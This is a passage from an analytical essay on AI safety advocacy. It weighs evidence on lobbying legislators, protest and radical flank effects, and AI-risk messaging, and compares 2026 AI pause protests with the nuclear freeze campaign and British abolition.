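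Legislators talk to each other, so those who received the results may have told colleagues who had not. Comparing the two groups would then understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data to allow for this and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large as the original one. But Coppock (2016) reported that a coding error had made those results incorrect, so the larger estimate should be set aside. Butler and Nickerson's own comparison did not depend on it.

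AI safety groups could copy the New Mexico method by paying for polls in individual districts. This should work best when legislators do not know what their constituents think, as is likely with frontier AI. However, legislators might trust a poll from an advocacy group less than one from academics, especially since support for AI rules varies with the question. An honest poll may also show that voters care about a local data centre and have no opinion on superintelligence.

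### Why private lobbying and public pressure gave different results

In these experiments, constituents changed legislators' votes and lobbyists did not change legislators' positions. That may not mean public advocacy works better, because the two groups also told legislators different things. The lobbyists offered expertise about a policy, while the constituents showed that somebody in the district wanted a particular vote. In New Mexico, researchers sent information about voters directly to legislators, without a public campaign, and this also changed votes. The content of a message and the legislator's trust in its sender may matter more than whether it arrives in public or in private.

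A fairer test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would use one bill and divide legislators into four groups. One would get a briefing from an advocate, one would get calls from constituents, one would get both, and one would get neither. If briefings and calls together achieved more than the sum of their separate effects, that would support the common claim that public and private advocacy reinforce each other.

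### Protest and the radical flank effect

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether radicals help or harm the moderates in the same cause. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether its movement also included a radical one. Participants supported the moderate group more when they had also read about a group with radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison.

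Simpson and his colleagues found that radical tactics helped the moderates, but a radical agenda on its own did not. The most radical AI safety organisations have usually combined sweeping demands with lawful methods. The finding about agendas gives little support to Holly Elmore's argument that an open call for a pause makes weaker measures look reasonable.

Their participants also had clear descriptions of two separate groups, so they knew which was which. Anton Leicht worried that outsiders would not be able to tell AI safety's radicals and moderates apart, and an experiment designed this way cannot test that. Researchers could also vary how separate the groups seem, for instance by telling some participants that both have the same donors.

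Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory. The polling company YouGov interviewed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a group demanding an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

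This was a before-and-after comparison with no random assignment. Interviewing the same people twice rules out a more environmentally minded second sample as the explanation, but not other causes. The annual UN climate conference took place in the same month as the protests, and people who started following climate news because of it could have heard more about both organisations.

Ostarek is research director of Social Change Lab, whose founder previously worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, according to the lab's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. That background is a reason to look for replication by researchers with no stake in protest, although the Just Stop Oil paper passed peer review.

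*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a more recent randomised trial that used real news coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They showed each article to about 26 people, 2,573 in all, and compared these readers with 649 people who were shown no article. Readers became more likely to name the environment as an important issue and more supportive of environmental policies, but less willing to call themselves environmentalists. Their concern about the environment did not change.

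Using a broad sample of articles makes the result more realistic than one based on a single invented protest. But the comparison group read no article, so some of the effect may come from reading about the environment rather than about the protest. A control group that read environmental news without a protest would separate the two. Fewer people also identified as environmentalists, which suggests that protests could harm organisations that need members, even if the cause gains support.

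### Which AI dangers people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their reasons are that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

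They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

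This method forces people to choose, which avoids the usual problem of respondents rating everything as important. But it measures only the relative strength of the messages, not how persuasive any of them is. A message about extinction could persuade many people to write to their representative and still come last because the other messages persuaded more. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether respondents' concern or behaviour changed, so "experimental validation", the paper's term for the test, is an overstatement.

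Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result. Without it, people picked mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Poor wording may also have hurt the existential risk messages, though they ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups. They ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

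The message about jobs had the top result, but it may not lead to political action. Participants in the researchers' own focus groups cared deeply about employment but seldom connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so someone who finds a message about job losses compelling can respond by taking a course.

A trial with Extinction Rebellion gives another reason to be careful with stated preferences. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that researchers showed advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely invited people to take part and others urgently told them to. People said they preferred the polite version, but the urgent one worked better.

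### Experiments on concern and action

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial of messages about AI in early 2026, with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about one of eleven possible harms, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored highest on the lab's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative to each other, not percentages of readers willing to act.

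Extinction did badly in both countries and with both methods, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the result. The studies disagree more about jobs. Americans ranked jobs first among six themes, while in Britain several other harms made people more willing to act than jobs did. National differences may explain some of this, but so may the difference between finding a message compelling and wanting to act on it. Trippenbach and his co-authors did not test environmental damage, so their ranking cannot contradict the British result on that subject.

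More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the total does not show which harm persuaded people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. Signing a petition online is also much easier than attending a meeting or changing a vote.

Two further findings complicate the advice to avoid messages about catastrophe. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because people could picture how it might happen. Within the trial, willingness to act was also correlated with anger but not with anxiety. This doesn't prove that making people angrier would make them more active, and anger can also lead to action that campaigners would not want.

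Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Three online experiments at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, tested this. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present problems such as disinformation. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Safety groups can therefore warn about extinction without taking attention from people who campaign on bias or disinformation, at least over the short period such an experiment covers.

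The Zurich experiments and the British trial measured different things, so their results on warnings about extinction don't necessarily conflict. A headline can make someone more worried about a danger without making them willing to spend an evening on it. A group that wants legislators to take extinction seriously may care mainly about how worried people are, while one that needs volunteers has to get people to act.

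Claims about larger effects often rest on weaker designs. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. This result does not come from a comparison with people who read something else, and people who have just read a warning may guess which answer the researcher hopes for. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a message test in which the most compelling message was a story with an identifiable victim. It recommends analogies that people can picture, such as a "population" of billions of AI systems, over technical descriptions.

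In an online experiment by Brodeur and others, negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made very little difference. Legislators, by contrast, treated information from a lobbyist very differently from information from a nonpartisan staff member. This may be because the public cares less about who is speaking, or because scientists and journalists are more alike than lobbyists and staff members. Comparing a scientist with an AI company or a protest group would better test whether the source matters to the public.

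King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, having been managed by an algorithm made little difference to workers' views on AI in government decisions, while factual information shifted those views significantly. Campaigners may therefore be wrong to expect that people will demand regulation simply because they use AI more at work.

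### From a state legislature to Congress

| Study | People studied | Random assignment? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman | 191 congressional offices | Yes | Who attended a meeting |
| Camp and colleagues | Legislators in two states | Yes | Public positions |
| Bergan and Cole | Michigan legislators | Yes | Support for a bill |
| Butler and Nickerson | New Mexico legislators | Yes | Votes |
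| Simpson, Willer and Feinberg | 2,772 online participants | Yes | Support for a moderate group |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 British adults | No, same people before and after | Support for Friends of the Earth |
| *Disruptive environmental activism* | 3,222 British adults | Yes | Environmental attitudes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Only of which messages appeared | Preferred messages |
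| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Yes | Willingness to act |
| University of Zurich | More than 10,000 Americans and Britons | Yes | Concern about AI risks |

None of these studies tested AI safety messages on legislators. Only Kalla and Broockman's study was set in Congress, and it did not measure what happened after the meeting. Any prediction of how calls about an AI bill would affect Congress therefore has to rely on results from another subject, another legislature or both.

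The difference in constituency size is an obvious problem. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that recommends contacting legislators, points out that members of Congress get more mail than state legislators because they represent far more people. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, or one for every 3,500, while a member of the US House represents around 760,000. Ten emails to a New Hampshire legislator therefore come from the same share of constituents as about 2,200 emails to a member of the US House. Congressional staff also sort and count the messages, and the member may never read one.

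The effect of AI's novelty is harder to predict. Most legislators already know what they think about smoking or bullying and can easily guess how voters will react. Many have no settled position on superintelligence, so a few calls or a good briefing might influence them more than on a familiar subject. But a legislator who doesn't understand a bill may put off deciding, follow the party leadership or wait for a colleague with more expertise. By late 2026 members of Congress had heard about AI from executives, voters and super PACs, so earlier results, from when the subject was new to them, might no longer have applied.

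Experiments also don't measure the other side's response. The researchers in Michigan could add a few calls without provoking a campaign against the bill. A national effort for binding AI rules would give companies a reason to increase their own lobbying and advertising, as happened with the RAISE Act when its sponsor ran for Congress. The net effect could be much smaller than the experiment suggests, or negative.

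Finally, the constituent experiments concerned measures on which legislators had to take a position. Many AI bills never reach a vote because a committee chair or party leader does not schedule them. For those bills, callers would have to persuade ordinary members to press for a vote, which takes more effort than casting one.

By Wiblin's count, ending debate on an AI bill in the new Senate would take four Republican votes. If 20 Republican senators were open to persuasion and calls raised each one's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points, as they did in Michigan, the campaign would gain an average of 2.4 votes, which is still too few. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the Michigan bill dealt with bullying in schools, while a Republican senator who voted for binding AI rules in 2026 would have been defying a president of the same party.

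## AI protests and their historical models

None of the experiments on legislators involved a protest. AI safety protests have also been too small and too recent for anyone to trace a law to them, so organisers argue from history. They most often cite the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, which grew from a four-page manifesto to a march of about a million people in just over two years.

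### From hunger strikes to a national walkout

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Its protests were often very small, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US explained that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, attended a brief PauseAI protest and decided that companies could easily ignore such events. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. A handful of other activists fasted in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Climate activists had used hunger strikes to pressure governments, but the AI hunger strikers addressed companies, so they could influence government only if politicians heard about the strikes.

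Trazzi wanted DeepMind to commit to pausing if its competitors did the same. Stop The AI Race, the group he organised, says DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would be open to this. *'Stop AI Race'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Hassabis's answer to a Bloomberg journalist was "I think so". This was not a commitment, and he might have said the same if there had been no hunger strike.

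Other activists wanted to go further than PauseAI allowed. Two people who had met through the group founded Stop AI to use civil resistance and direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups condemned all violence. PauseAI's rules already excluded such behaviour, but it still had to distance itself in public, an example of the shared reputation problem that Leicht had warned about.

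Lawful marches grew in the first half of 2026. In February, PauseAI UK marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies with several partner groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm AI already does. PauseAI UK called the march the largest ever to focus only on the risks of AI.

In March, Stop the AI Race marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco and called on their chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). The group marched again in July, to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Estimates of the July crowd ranged from over 200 (San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Hindustan Times, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*) to about 400, and a local news site reported "hundreds" (Hunter 2026,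 *Photos*). The writer Robin Sloan joined because he admired the group's single demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

Far fewer people came on 17 September. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. The marchers went from OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall, where they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation had alarmed legislators since the July march, but they did not draw a larger crowd. One reason may be that the September march was on a Thursday morning and the July one on a Saturday.

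Irreplaceable organised the first attempt at a national protest, a walkout on 20 October across 50 cities and college campuses. It demanded that AI development stop while Congress and the public set rules. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions had launched the group in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students took part at one New York campus. If each of the 50 sites drew between 25 and 100 people, the national total was between 1,250 and 5,000.

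A month later, protesters gathered in New York and San Francisco on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Police arrested several of them in New York, according to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026).

| Protest in 2026 | Reported turnout | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| London, February | About 300, by the count of PauseAI UK, an organiser | Companies, judging by the route |
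| San Francisco, 21 March | Dozens (Campbell); 189 (Stop The AI Race, the organiser) | Company heads |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Hundreds (Hunter); over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 400 (Financial Express) | Company heads |
| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen (Torrez); dozens (Africanews) | Companies, their employees and the city government |
| 50 cities and campuses, 20 October | About two dozen at OpenAI (KQED); dozens at SUNY Purchase (News 12) | Congress and state governments |
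| New York and San Francisco, 19 November | About 30 in New York and three times as many in San Francisco (Elbadil) | Anthropic, investors and governments |

Irreplaceable's December campaign to halt frontier development is also aimed at Congress. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects the position of politicians who want to let AI companies proceed freely to "break dramatically", WPXI reported. By the end of 2026, the best-funded protest group was asking legislators to restrain AI companies, whereas the hunger strikers of 2025 had asked the companies to restrain themselves.

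### The nuclear freeze

In her 1980 "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", the defence analyst Randall Forsberg urged the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon or asked one country to act alone. Forsberg thought most people avoided such campaigns because they involved technical arguments.

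In *Freeze AI!*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Lovely (2026) argues for copying the nuclear freeze campaign. He argues that the freeze attracted people far beyond the peace movement because it was easy to understand and asked the same of the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1980, activists put it on the ballot in three Massachusetts state Senate districts, and it won 59% of the vote in places that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballot measures passed almost everywhere and covered about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in the country's history. Lovely draws on the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the movement's most significant backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone".

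The campaign also had allies in Congress. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House rejected a freeze by two votes that August, then passed a version by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but the resolution was not binding and amendments had weakened it. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The two votes allowed House members to satisfy both the movement and President Reagan. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and Reagan won 49 states the following year.

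Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced Reagan, who signed a treaty in 1987 abolishing a class of land-based missiles. Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives protesters much of the credit. Reagan had first proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, partly to calm mass protests in Western Europe. Beth Fischer, a political scientist, argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed his approach in January 1984, mainly because a series of crises the previous autumn had made him fear an accidental war. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the freeze campaign. Other accounts emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

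These explanations are compatible. Protest may have made arms control politically useful to Reagan, while Gorbachev made an agreement possible. But the two countries never adopted the freeze. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* gives a much simpler history, in which a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." But the United States deployed new missiles in Europe seventeen months after the rally, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in response, and the treaty took another four years.

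Rothman attacks the comparison in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026), published in the conservative National Review. He considers the people who want to freeze AI dogmatic and uncompromising, and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Reagan's administration had argued that a freeze would preserve the Soviet lead in medium-range missiles and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate cuts. The Soviet Union agreed to scrap those missiles in the 1987 treaty only after NATO had deployed its own, which gives this argument some support.

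An AI freeze would have the opposite problem, because it would preserve an American lead. China therefore has more reason than the United States to refuse, and its state media had already objected to Amodei's milder proposal on these grounds.

### British abolition

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British movement against the slave trade. He told Transformer that the movement changed people's minds "very quickly", even though the trade was deeply embedded in the economy.

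Public opinion on the slave trade changed quickly, but the law did not. Campaigners formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. William Wilberforce spoke for them in the House of Commons, while former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano won support around the country. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, and the Commons voted to end it gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. Britain then went to war with revolutionary France, and mass campaigning began to look disloyal.

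The abolitionists recovered by taking a quieter approach. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped design a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign and enemy colonies. His allies presented it as a war measure and said little about the cruelty of the trade. The bill ended much of the trade, so fewer people had a reason to defend the rest when Parliament voted to abolish it entirely in 1807.

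The abolition campaign is a better precedent than the freeze for combining public and private advocacy. Petitions gave sympathetic politicians a reason to act, and those politicians later found a bill that also served the government's other aims. But the 1807 Act came twenty years after the committee was founded. Parliament did not vote to abolish slavery itself until 1833, when it also agreed to pay the owners £20 million.

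### Time, companies and foreign rivals

Few people in AI safety think they have twenty years, and Amodei's September warning was about the next six to twelve months. Even the Big Ask, the British climate campaign, needed about three years to get its law. The freeze campaign is a more encouraging precedent, at least for how quickly a movement can build support. Irreplaceable was only about four months old in December, too young to compare with the freeze campaign, which held its great march in its third year.

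A disaster could shorten the timetable. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which has advised the US government on AI risk, predicted that an AI system would eventually cause many deaths and that Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi Jinping. This is only a guess, but if he is right, slow private work on how to enforce an agreement could matter more than the size of any march held before the disaster.

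Companies own frontier AI, whereas the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons that Forsberg wanted to freeze. Stop the AI Race therefore asked chief executives to promise to pause if every other major lab in the world made the same promise. A chief executive who agrees commits to little, because the promise takes effect only once all the others have made it. The demand could still help governments, since companies that had all promised to pause would find it harder to oppose a law requiring one.

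Protesters have more power over a company when they can influence its customers. In November 2026 parents and teachers protested against AI in schools, rallying outside Google's New York headquarters and in six other cities, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026). Just over a week earlier, Google had announced that it would switch off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on. The rallies came too late to cause that decision, but earlier complaints from parents may have contributed to it. School systems in New York and Los Angeles, both Google customers, had also restricted pupils' use of AI.

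This kind of pressure would be much harder to put on frontier research, because companies can pay for it with investors' money. Abolitionists faced a similar limit. Hundreds of thousands of Britons gave up slave-grown sugar in the early 1790s, but the slave trade continued until Parliament banned it.

International competition weakens the comparison with abolition most. Britain could stop its own ships from carrying slaves even if other countries continued, and each voyage it prevented spared people from slavery. An American ban on frontier AI, however, would not protect Americans from a dangerous Chinese system. The nuclear freeze campaign is a closer model because Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together.

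However, each rival must be able to check that the other has stopped. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines in the 1980s, although monitoring weapons factories would have been harder. Data centres are also visible from above, but a photograph does not show whether one is training a new model or running an old one. Harris said the United States did not yet have the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence. Halting production of training chips, as researchers proposed in October, would partly avoid this problem because inspectors could watch a small number of factories.

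Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that treaties restrain countries at all. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that American promises of protection did far more than the treaty to dissuade others. The argument about American protection is strong, but four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is a small number for a technology that many governments could have developed. The treaty may have helped even if it was not the main cause. A treaty on AI would also have to restrain the two leading countries themselves, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not do.

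### One demand and many grievances

Social Change Lab, the British research group that also ran the trial of messages about AI harms, studied whether AI safety could become a popular movement. In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that civil society's response to AI was small, concentrated in rich countries, and divided between groups concerned with present harms and groups concerned with extinction. Civic safety work received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Because that total includes everything companies spend on building AI, the percentage shows how outmatched campaigners are, but not how much money they need.

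The researchers thought social movements might be particularly well suited to AI because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably, and movements can press companies and governments to be cautious. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the lab listed money and political opportunity among a movement's needs. It saw an opportunity in some governments' growing willingness to regulate technology companies, but called the industry's lobbying a formidable obstacle.

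The study describes the field and draws lessons from other causes, so it can't show that a larger AI movement would change policy. The lab also has some stake in the answer. According to Manifund, the lab's recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate protests.

Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they agree on the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. Her example of a useful radical flank was Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular, but according to the lab's research, they drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups with roughly the same goal then achieved changes in policy. Rogers was less sure that AI groups could agree on one goal, though she thought it might be possible if they met regularly.

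The October walkout shows why she had doubts. In Denver, an organiser called for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres (Denver7, *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). Students in Tallahassee were mainly worried about surveillance (WTXL, *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). In Boston, the president of a teachers' union demanded "Schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News, *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). At the November protest in New York, some people also wanted to abolish the federal immigration agency and end wars.

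The nuclear freeze coalition also had a varied membership, including radical pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget, but they could all repeat the same demand. Irreplaceable has borrowed the word "freeze" and added other aims. It promises supporters "a say" in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown" of systems that threaten humanity. A government could offer the first two but refuse the slowdown, and many supporters might be content.

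The walkout's partners also covered a narrower political range than the freeze coalition. They included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but few groups that would appeal to conservatives. Irreplaceable, like the freeze, needs Republican votes. The freeze had won in districts that voted for Reagan, which gave Republicans in Congress a reason to consider it.

The November 2026 ballot measures against data centres may be the closest recent equivalent to the freeze referendums, which asked people directly about national weapons policy. However, a vote against a data centre can be about noise or electricity bills. AI safety groups could put a freeze-style advisory question about frontier AI on local ballots, including in Republican districts. The results would give legislators better evidence than a walkout does of whether voters who reject a data centre also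 want to stop the development of more powerful models.
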